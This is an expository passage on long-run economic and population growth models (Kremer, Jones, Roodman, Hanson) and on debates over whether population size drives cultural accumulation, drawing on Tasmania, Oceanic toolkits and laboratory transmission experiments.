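Kremer tested the equation on a population series that begins with 125,000 people a million years ago and reaches 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Across the 37 periods between dates in the series, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight.

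The match is looser than these figures suggest. In Kremer's table, the population was 5 million in 5000 BC and grew by 0.03 per cent a year. By 1000 BC it was ten times larger but grew only about four times as fast. The Mongol invasions, the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty pushed growth to zero or below. Much of the fit comes from the last few centuries, though he found a rising trend before the Industrial Revolution too.

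A good fit also doesn't show by itself that larger populations caused the acceleration. Technology might have sped itself up, with each idea leading to more ideas regardless of how many people there were. Kremer calculated that this would produce the same population curve if the yearly increase in technology were proportional to roughly the fourth power of its level. But then a doubling of technology, like the one after the Second World War, would have raised its percentage growth rate eightfold. That didn't happen, so he concluded that the number of people mattered.

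### Regions that the sea cut off

Around 10,000 BC the ice sheets melted and the rising sea flooded land bridges, which left several populations with almost no contact. If they started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have progressed faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus reconnected the Americas with the Old World.

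| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |

He ranked their technology in the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and the Tasmanians, who had lost some of their skills, had an even simpler toolkit. The people of Flinders Island (about 680 square kilometres) died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to size, the four regions that were still inhabited would have fallen into this order by chance only one time in 24.

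However, the one-in-24 figure assumes that every order was otherwise equally likely. A larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, so it would have an advantage even if it had no more inventors. Four or five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

Kremer's model matches the order of the differences better than their sizes. When he set inventiveness high enough to reproduce the Old World's actual density, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the number in the table. That level of inventiveness was also more than six times what his world population series implied. He could raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 by assuming a larger initial population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The comparison supports the claim that larger connected populations progress faster, but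 gives little reason to trust the exact exponent in *c* × *L*².

### Why the curve broke

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population over the previous two millennia and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently meant the date as a joke, but the trend had been remarkably steady. Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots how long the economy took to double and finds that for most of history the trend pointed to infinite growth in the early 21st century.

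If each billion people adds half a percentage point to the annual growth rate, the population should take 100 years to go from one billion to two, 50 years to reach four and 25 years to reach eight. The actual doublings took a little over a century, about 45 years and about 48 years, with the last ending in 2022. David Roodman (2020) noted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, that the growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had since fallen by half.

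Kremer's fuller model allows for this. In the simple version, population adjusts to better technology at once. In reality, people can only have children so fast, so as technology speeds up, population growth eventually falls behind and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, perhaps because they invest more in each child's education or lose more earnings by staying at home. Better technology no longer adds enough people to keep growth accelerating.

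In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) uses the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates, to explain why world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years but income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. As long as more output led to more people, growth in population, capital and technology could reinforce one another. After birth rates fell, capital and technology continued to accumulate, but population no longer responded to output in the same way.

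The end of hyperbolic population growth is therefore compatible with Kremer's mechanism. It also shows that such growth can continue for thousands of years and then stop within a decade or two because one link in the feedback loop has weakened.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Charles Jones raised a separate doubt, about step 4 of the derivation. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), he pointed out that the number of researchers in advanced countries had risen dramatically since the Second World War, while productivity had grown at a steady or falling rate. If twice as many researchers gave twice the growth rate, growth should have soared. He proposed a more general equation, which economists now often write as:

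d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant for their general productivity. The exponent *λ* (lambda) determines how much output rises as researchers are added. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. It falls below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and may exceed 1 if larger groups let people specialise and exchange ideas.

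The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If *β* is 0, a given number of researchers produce the same percentage improvement each year at any level of technology, as Kremer's simplest model assumes. If it is 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage improvement shrinks. Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks. If *β* were negative, progress would make further percentage gains easier, and technology would explode even with a constant number of researchers.

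When *β* is positive, the growth rate of technology falls if the number of researchers stays constant. Steady exponential growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising. If it rises at a rate *n*, technology grows in the long run at *λ* × *n*/*β*. For example, if *λ* is 1, *β* is 2 and *n* is 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the decline in research productivity industry by industry. Their best-known figure is for semiconductors. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled roughly every two years for decades (Moore's law), but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in agriculture, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

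Their estimates of *β* vary greatly. It is about 0.2 for semiconductors, because the enormous improvement in chips needed a comparatively modest increase in effort, and about 3 for the US economy. If Kremer's account of population is combined with Jones's equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to *L* raised to the power *λ* − *β*(1−*a*). With *λ* at 1 and 1−*a* at one third, population growth is still hyperbolic when *β* is 0.2 or even 2, but it is only exponential when *β* is 3, because the exponent is then zero.

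One of Ben Garfinkel's objections in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is that Kremer's model might no longer predict hyperbolic growth if researchers estimated a key parameter, *β*, from more recent data. However, a *β* from the 20th-century United States need not apply to people who were working out how to store grain. Kremer got a *β* of 0.6 by combining modern growth rates with his ancient series, but this estimate assumes that the ancient series is right.

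Later replies to Bloom and his colleagues question whether they measured ideas at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and colleagues (2025) linked patents to American firms over 46 years and found that researchers were producing more patents each, with little sign of a general fall in high-quality ones. They attribute the weaker growth to factors unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, though, because firms can also file more of them for legal reasons. The reply weakens the claim about the whole economy more than the one about chips, where engineers can count transistors directly.

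Even if ideas get harder to find, progress can accelerate if research effort grows quickly enough. Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models with diminishing returns to research need a growing population for steady growth, but allow explosive growth if more output leads to more people. Growth accelerates when this feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

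### Roodman's curve

Roodman studied gross world product, the total output of the world economy, rather than population because he considered output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BC at 1.6 billion dollars a year (4 million people at a subsistence income of 400 dollars each, in 1990 prices) and ends in 2019 at 74 trillion.

A simple example shows why he expects acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people invest enough to double everything except technology, output doubles, as if they had built a second copy of the economy. If they double technology as well, output quadruples, because each of the other inputs also becomes twice as productive. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, which raises every input, including technology, from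 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. The growth rate rises because investors can increase technology in the same way as everything else.

Roodman's statistical model lets the growth rate rise with output but adds random shocks, so that a plague or a war affects everything after it. He ran it 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, and actual history mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the model put the median date of infinite output at 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. It treated such an explosion as almost certain to happen eventually.

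In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman estimated that the growth rate of output rises with its level to the power of about 0.55. This corresponds to an *r* of 1.55 in the general equation, against Kremer's 2. Each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. The curve is gentler than Kremer's, but it still reaches infinity in finite time, as does any curve with an exponent above zero. Rejecting exact proportionality, Garfinkel's main target, therefore does not rule out hyperbolic growth.

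Roodman also found a serious weakness in his model when he fitted it to the data up to each date and tested its prediction of the next value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulated paths, while all four values after 1990 were low relative to the predictions. The errors would not have clustered this way if growth had followed the model with independent shocks. He concluded that 19th-century growth probably broke with the past, and that the model cannot fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

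Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation fails beyond some point. For instance, innovations take time to spread, and this delay alone keeps output finite. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model's output shot upward and then collapsed. He thinks another economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, with AI as the most plausible cause, but he does not treat 2047 as a forecast.

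### Hanson's phases

Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky that AI takeoff would be gradual, sees a few separate periods of steady growth where Roodman sees one accelerating curve. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) divides two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry. Within each period, the economy doubled at regular intervals and grew by a factor of a few hundred in total. Growth in each period was about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

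In Hanson's formula, the Industrial Revolution is a smoother transition than the shift to farming. Farming largely replaced hunting, so hunting had little effect on total growth soon after farming became more productive. Industry worked alongside farming because factory workers still had to eat, so slow growth in farming held back total growth for longer.

If another transition followed the same pattern, he thought, a new period might begin within the next century, and the economy would then double in days. He said the evidence suggested this only weakly, and two transitions could hardly support more. Roodman extrapolated to the transition after that, which could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds, so the phases would themselves speed up towards a singularity. Over a long enough span, a series of ever faster phases looks much like hyperbolic growth with a kink at each transition.

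The two descriptions differ more over a short span. A hyperbola links the timing of the next acceleration to the present size of the economy, while Hanson's phases allow centuries of steady growth to end in a sharp change. Roodman has said he finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that these may all be in the past, but he knows of no simple theory that would generate them. Hanson's phases describe when growth changed but not why. Kremer offers an explanation, but it fits some of the changes badly.

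### What the early figures rest on

The early data cannot show whether growth was hyperbolic or rose in a single transition. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined several archaeological datasets, some of which economists had apparently not used before, and found almost no evidence of hyperbolic growth before modern times. The best-grounded datasets were, if anything, slight evidence against it. He accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

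Other series provide little independent support, because they share sources. Hanson (2000) explains in the revised version of his paper that his figures come from the economist Brad De Long, who used Kremer's population estimates. For years without income data, De Long inferred income from population growth, using a relationship that held between about 1850 and 1950. Angus Maddison's widely used series also relies heavily on the atlas from which Kremer took most of his figures, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a data note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

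Whether population growth appears to speed up before 1500 can depend on a single estimate. In Kremer's main series, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by about 0.061 per cent a year from then to 1500. But his appendix includes estimates by the economist Colin Clark, who put the population in AD 14 at 256 million instead of about 170 million. With Clark's estimate, growth slows from about 0.041 per cent a year before AD 14 to 0.034 per cent a year between then and 1500.

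The very slow growth before farming is much more certain. A population that grew by even 0.037 per cent a year for 190,000 years would have multiplied by more than 10^30, so the average over that period must have been far lower. Historians also have much better data for the centuries since 1500. Growth has therefore clearly accelerated twice, but there is little evidence about how it changed in the 11,000 years between.

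Christiano replied under Garfinkel's post that removing the bad data should mostly return people to what they thought before seeing it. He considered continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis, since three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers, and said the exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly. Others thought that detailed stories about particular inventions made separate jumps more plausible. Garfinkel doubted that the alternative had to be three clean exponentials. He thought growth within each era was more likely to have been irregular, beneath some rough upper limit.

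*A note on historical economic growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit. This seems right for the period as a whole, but the figures before 1500 are almost worthless as evidence about a particular curve. A forecaster who extends a hyperbola to 2047 is relying mostly on the last five centuries.

### Long stasis in stone

Stone tools are a more direct record of cultural accumulation than population, and they survive from more than three million years ago. They changed very little for most of that time. Toolmakers produced broadly similar handaxes for more than a million years. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technical progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years it assigns to anatomically modern humans. Even if modern brains appeared only 40,000 years ago, as some researchers hold, there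 was little progress for tens of thousands of years afterward.

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date the start of accumulation. They counted the steps needed to make different kinds of stone tools. They then used the tools of other primates, and experiments in which people made stone tools, to estimate how complex tools could become without cumulative culture. Ancient toolmaking clearly exceeded this level only after about 600,000 years ago. This was some 300,000 years before *Homo sapiens* appeared, so other human species probably had cumulative culture too.

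This date is the latest that accumulation is likely to have started. Wood, fibre and knowledge about plants leave few traces, and people may have accumulated them while their stone tools remained simple. Paige and Perreault used the stricter definition of cumulative culture, and under Mesoudi and Thornton's minimum criteria accumulation could have begun much earlier. Boyd and colleagues note that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that do not learn culturally, so simple objects are poor evidence for or against cumulative culture.

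Kremer's equation explains slow progress among a few hundred thousand people, because few people make few inventions. It is worse at explaining long periods of no change that end in sudden bursts, such as the appearance of new tools and art in Europe around 45,000 years ago, in the Upper Palaeolithic. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* discusses proposals that growing populations, rather than changes in the brain, caused some of these bursts.

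### Models that produce leaps

Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, showed how bursts can come from the way inventions depend on one another. In their model, several kinds of innovation happen at different rates. A rare "lucky leap" introduces something fundamentally new, such as the first fish hook. It opens up a set of related tools that are much easier to find, such as lines, weights and better hooks. People can also combine leaps. The number of tools jumps after each leap and levels off once people have found most of what it made possible.

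The same model can also produce exponential growth, depending on how often each kind of innovation occurs. If leaps are rare, the number of tools grows in steps. If each new tool raises the chance of more leaps and combinations, the steps come so close together that they look like a smooth curve. The model also produces sudden losses, since a change in the environment can make many tools useless at once, and knowledge held by a small group of specialists can be lost when they die. A sudden change in the archaeological record is therefore not enough to show that people's abilities had changed.

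*Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* describes another route, in which culture makes life easier in any way and so gives each generation a head start. Accumulation can then go through phases of acceleration. It can also be bistable, meaning that the same society could remain at a low or a high level depending on where it started, so temporary good fortune could have permanent effects.

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, asked under what conditions accumulation can continue indefinitely. They represent a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as another string. The closer the match between them, the better the technology serves those needs. Longer strings stand for greater complexity. In each generation the society gains resources in proportion to the match and the complexity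 of its needs, and loses resources for whatever part of its technology does not match. For example, if both strings have length 100 and match by 80 per cent, it gains 80 units and loses 20.

The society spends resources on random additions, deletions and alterations to either string, so its resources determine how many changes it can make. It adopts some changes regardless of their effect and others only if they improve the match. Winters and Charbonneau varied the proportion of each. A society stopped when it had used up its resources, including an initial reserve of 100.

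About 98 per cent of all runs ended this way. When societies adopted changes mostly at random, technology and needs drifted apart and resources soon ran out. When they adopted almost only improvements, most of the survivors stayed simple, because the two strings matched so well that there was little left to improve. Lasting growth came mainly from strong selection on both strings with some randomness. The setting that most often reached the limit of 10,000 generations did so in 11.4 per cent of its runs.

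In a minority of runs, growth accelerated sharply. More complex societies earned more resources, which let them try more changes and find more useful ones. If the match stays constant, the number of attempts is proportional to complexity, so this loop alone suggests roughly exponential growth. The acceleration depends on the assumption that resources rise with the complexity of needs without diminishing returns.

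The 98 per cent failure rate averages over every combination of settings, including many with almost no chance of success, and each simulated society is alone, whereas real ones can borrow from neighbours. It therefore doesn't estimate how often real societies fail. The more useful result is that needs have to expand along with technology, as demand for rubber grew with the motor car.

### Smooth or stepped

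The same history can look like a gradual climb or a series of jumps, depending on how it is drawn, and Roodman plots his series in three ways. On ordinary axes, output stays near zero for thousands of years and then shoots up. When equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiples, the line still bends upward. The third graph also spaces the dates so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally far apart. The points then lie almost on a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions become what he calls "gentle ripples".

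Growth looks smooth on that graph partly because the horizontal axis compresses earlier dates. A century around 8000 BC takes up about 0.4 per cent of the distance between two of the marks, compared with 30 per cent for the century before 1947, so an ancient burst of growth that lasted 100 years would be invisible. Roodman also took the 2047 date from his model, so the line is straight partly because of the fitting. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* avoids dates by plotting doubling times against the size of the economy, and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with size. But this plot doesn't show how suddenly the changes came.

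Whether growth looks sudden or gradual also depends on what is measured. Stone tools may change abruptly when people learn a new technique, while their population takes centuries to respond. Income per person stayed near subsistence for most people until about 1800, so a graph of income shows one large break where a graph of population shows a long rise. A world total can also hide local jumps. Suppose a region with 1 per cent of the world's output suddenly starts growing by 5 per cent a year while the rest of the world doesn't grow. World growth starts at 0.05 per cent a year and reaches about 0.5 per cent after 46 years and 2.5 per cent after 92, so the region's sudden change appears in the total as a century of steady acceleration. On a graph of the last 10,000 years, that century would again look like a jump.

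The time scale changes the size of a discontinuity in the same way. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.073 per cent a year between the years 1 and 1600. Between 1800 and 1900 it grew from 900 million to 1,625 million, which would have taken about 800 years at the earlier rate. With one data point per century, this is a discontinuity of some 700 years. With annual data, even a typical year of the 1880s brought only about 11 years' worth of growth at the earlier rate, and only slightly more than the year before.

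## Population size and contact between groups

Kremer's principle that fewer people make fewer inventions could explain why the isolated Tasmanians invented less than mainland Australians, but it doesn't explain why they might have lost skills their ancestors brought with them. Some anthropologists think small groups also find it harder to keep what they already know, though others have disputed this for about twenty years.

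### Copying the best person in the group

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) gives the best-known version of this idea. In its model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one, such as the best net-maker. Most learners end up less skilled than she was, because nets are hard to make and watching her reveals only part of what she knows. A few end up more skilled, through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best learner. A large group will probably include someone who surpasses her. In a small group, even the best learner may be less skilled than she was, and then everyone's nets get slightly worse.

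Henrich describes a skill with two numbers. The first, *α* (alpha), is how far the most common result among the learners falls below the person they copied. The second, *β* (beta), is how much the learners' results differ from one another. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood of the year. If *N* is the number of learners and *z* their average skill, the argument goes as follows:

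1. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people is on average *β* × ln *N* above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. The people who copy her mostly end up about *α* below her, but the few with very good results raise their average by 0.577*β*.
3. The new generation's average is therefore *z* + *β* ln *N* − *α* + 0.577*β*, and the change from one generation to the next is:

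change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The group keeps a skill if this change is zero or more, which requires a population of at least e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). Suppose that *α*/*β* is 7 for a simple spear and 9 for a fishing net. The group then needs about 620 learners to keep the spear and about 4,550 to keep the net, so a group of 4,000 keeps the spear and slowly loses the net. The table shows the change per generation when *β* is 1.

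| Learners | Spear (*α* = 7) | Net (*α* = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 million | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 1 billion | +14.3 | +12.3 |

Population enters the formula only through its logarithm, so each doubling adds 0.69*β* to the gain per generation, whether the group grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Spear-making improves about 15 times as fast with a million learners as with a thousand, but less than twice as fast with a billion as with a million. A change in population therefore matters most near the critical size, where it can determine whether people improve a skill or lose it.

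Variety among the learners also helps. If they all misunderstand the net-maker in the same way, *β* is small and nobody improves on her, but if they misunderstand her in many different ways, some of them end up making better nets. Every miscopied step was a loss in the earlier copying-fidelity calculation, whereas in Henrich's model learners never copy exactly and their errors supply the improvements, as long as other people can recognise the good ones.

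### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. After the rising sea cut the island off, its people lived in isolation until Europeans began arriving in the 18th century. The Europeans recorded only about 24 items in the Tasmanians' toolkit. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

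Henrich argues that the Tasmanians lost skills they once had. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. Stone tools became finer over the same period. People had probably used some of the lost bone tools to make warm clothing, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and smeared themselves with grease. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, although fish had once supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat people ate. Tasmanians refused fish with disgust when Europeans offered it.

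In Henrich's model, some skills can improve while others decline, because each skill has its own critical population. He started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, left out children and old people, and halved the rest because men and women learned different crafts. That left 800 to 1,000 learners, enough to keep skills with an *α*/*β* of up to about 7.4, which includes the spear in the example but not the net.

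He also had to explain why the Tasmanians did not recover the lost skills in the next few thousand years. If they had lost nets through bad luck, somebody should have reinvented them and others should have taken them up. In the model, individuals can reinvent a net many times, but each time most people who copy it do worse and too few surpass the inventor, so the net disappears again before it leaves a trace that archaeologists could find.

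Climate doesn't seem to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools. Henrich compared them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south on a similar diet but had nets, snares, bows, barbed spears, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. The Ona and Yahgan were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. When the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt compared the food-getting tools of 23 foraging groups, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest.

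Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this history. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and teaching their children songs and dances, all of which are harder to learn. If the Tasmanians had lost skills because they were hard to copy, these should have disappeared before bone points.

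Vaesen and colleagues credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam. Whether the Tasmanians ever fished is also disputed. Henrich reports a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, though this would not explain why the later layers contain seal bones but no fish bones. He says the puzzle would remain either way, because a people who never learned to fish on such a coast would be as puzzling as a people who stopped.

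But the difference matters for his model. If Tasmanians never had nets or spear-throwers, their simple toolkit could come from having few inventors, as Kremer supposed, and would be no evidence that small groups lose skills. Although the comparison with the mainland is good evidence that Tasmanians had a simpler toolkit, it is weak evidence that their toolkit had declined. The loss of canoes in the Torres Islands, a remote part of Vanuatu, is a clearer case. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy boats, but early in the 20th century the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found their descendants using bamboo rafts too flimsy for fishing. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to show why the canoes were lost.

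### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the model because children in small societies seem to learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if everyone copies a parent or the most common behaviour. If people copy at random, it has an effect only within a certain range. They add that a group that loses its best teachers can practise more, or may accept the loss. A village whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 may keep its nets, especially if it has fewer people to feed.

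Henrich had already included learning from parents in 2004. If a proportion *p* of learning is from the most skilled person and the rest is from parents, his original formula is multiplied by *p*. The group then improves or declines more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that copying only parents is a special case. They argued that people in small societies learn first from their parents and then from others who do better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

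Their account of how people learn is the more realistic one, but the threshold stays unchanged only if children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, as multiplying the whole formula by *p* implies. If they instead lose as much as people who copy the best, half of learning is from parents, and the spread of skill stays the same, the critical population for the spear rises from about 620 to about 380,000. Real losses are presumably somewhere in between, because a child has years to learn from a parent and perhaps only a few visits to watch a master. The critical population is therefore very sensitive to details of learning that nobody has measured in ancient societies.

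Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel curve with a normal curve and found that larger groups still did better, though by less. On a normal curve, the best of 1,000 people is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above it, so the advantage of numbers grows even more slowly than the logarithm of group size. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) makes a related objection, that the model works as intended only if the best people are implausibly skilled.

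Henrich and colleagues list about a dozen other models, with different assumptions, in which larger or better connected populations accumulate more culture, at least under some conditions. In one, people copy at random, but small groups lose traits more easily because fewer people know each one. Because these models agree, the general idea is much better supported than any particular value for the critical population size.

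### Counting tools

Field researchers cannot observe *α* and *β*, so most count tools and tool parts instead, using a method Oswalt devised. In a study of Pacific islands, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one unit, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. The count is only a rough guide to how hard something is to copy, since a one-piece boomerang may be harder to make well than a trap with many simple parts. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) also point out in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that the models themselves define complexity in different ways.

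The best-known evidence that population matters is *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010), which compared the fishing and shore-gathering tools of ten island societies at about the time of early European contact. Islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

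The data also include a rating of each society's contact with other islands as low or high. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people and high contact, had 43 kinds of tool, whereas Manus, with 13,000 people and low contact, had only 28. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and high contact, had 19. Ten societies are too few to separate the effects of size, contact and local conditions with any precision.

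Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*. Among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Population size alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation on one measure and 39 per cent on the other, and its influence remained after they controlled for other factors.

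Hunter-gatherers do not show the pattern. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study by Collard's team in which environmental risk seemed to explain the toolkits of North American foragers between the 16th and 18th centuries better than group size did. People who may starve if one hunt fails have good reason to make specialised equipment, however few of them there are. Read (2012) also argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support Henrich's model.

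Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two supported a link between population and tools: the Pacific study and one of food-producing societies. Even in these two, specialization may explain the link. Larger societies often have full-time specialists, and a blacksmith who works at his forge all day can learn more complicated techniques than a farmer who makes his own tools. Population and tools would then be linked even if having more people to copy gave no advantage.

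Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. Their theory is about the effective population, the number of independent learners that would produce the same rate of improvement as the actual group. A census of one tribe does not measure this if its members trade, marry and hunt with their neighbours. For example, one of the negative studies found no relationship between population and the variety of stone points in Texas, and attributed the variety to environmental risk. But the bow and arrow had spread across North America over several thousand years before it reached Texas. However risky their environment, people who had never encountered the bow could not simply have adopted it, and nobody in Australia invented it in 50,000 years.

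This explains the difference between islands and continents well, since the sea makes it easier to say who belongs to which population. But it also makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers measure contact independently, its defenders can answer any negative result by saying that the relevant population was a different one. The term "effective population" also needs care. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) uses definitions from population genetics and finds that the effective population falls when many people copy one person, and that migration between groups does not always raise it. In Henrich's model, everyone copies one person in each generation, yet the size of the whole group matters because each learner is a separate chance to improve on her.

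Genetic estimates of ancient populations have not resolved the matter either. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas argued that complex tools and art appeared in several parts of the world once the population there had reached the density of Europe's at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic. Vaesen and colleagues countered with newer genetic estimates, in which Europe's population was at a low point when complex tools and art appeared there. Henrich and colleagues replied that these methods cannot tell a large population from one divided into groups that rarely mix. Division makes a population look larger in genetic estimates, but in the models it makes the population worse at keeping skills. Genetic data may therefore hide a real effect of population on technology, and they are poor evidence for either side.

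### Experiments with larger groups

Laboratory experiments let researchers control who sees whose work. In a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and three colleagues, people in groups of two, four, eight or 16 designed an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned at the start and found improvements more often. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues compared chains in which each learner could study one predecessor with chains in which each could study five. Those who could study five were better at editing images and at retaining knot-tying skills.

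In a 2010 experiment by Caldwell and Millen, people folding paper planes could see the work of one, two or three predecessors. The planes flew no further when people had more predecessors' work to study. But everyone had the same total time, so a person with three planes to study could spend only a third as long on each as a person with one.

In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) removed this problem by giving people the same viewing time for each plane. They assigned 543 students to chains of eight generations in which each person saw one, two or four planes from the generation before. In a fourth condition, students worked alone and built eight planes each. Larger groups produced better and more varied planes in the first generation, so there was more to learn from. But over the eight generations, flight distance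 rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one plane and by 0.22 metres when they saw two, and fell by 0.23 metres when they saw four. The last two changes were not statistically significant.

Students working alone gained 1.38 metres. This comparison favours the lone students, as Fay and colleagues acknowledge, because each had eight attempts and each member of a chain had only one. The comparison between the chains is better controlled. To find out why the larger groups failed, Fay and colleagues had judges rate how closely each plane resembled those of the previous generation. In every condition students copied the better planes more closely, but they copied all planes less exactly when they had more to look at. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs, with their distances and methods of construction, are too much to hold in mind.

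In Henrich's formula, this would mean that *α* rises with the number of people one tries to learn from. Going from one plane to four adds *β* × ln 4, or about 1.4*β*, to the expected gain. If the extra confusion raises *α* by more than that, learners are better off with one plane. The students in the Derex and Muthukrishna experiments avoided this problem because they could focus on the most successful design and ignore the others. The psychologist J. P. Martens objected that people can usually do this in real life too, for example by copying someone with a good reputation. In *Reply to Martens* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues called this plausible but said their experiment could not test it.

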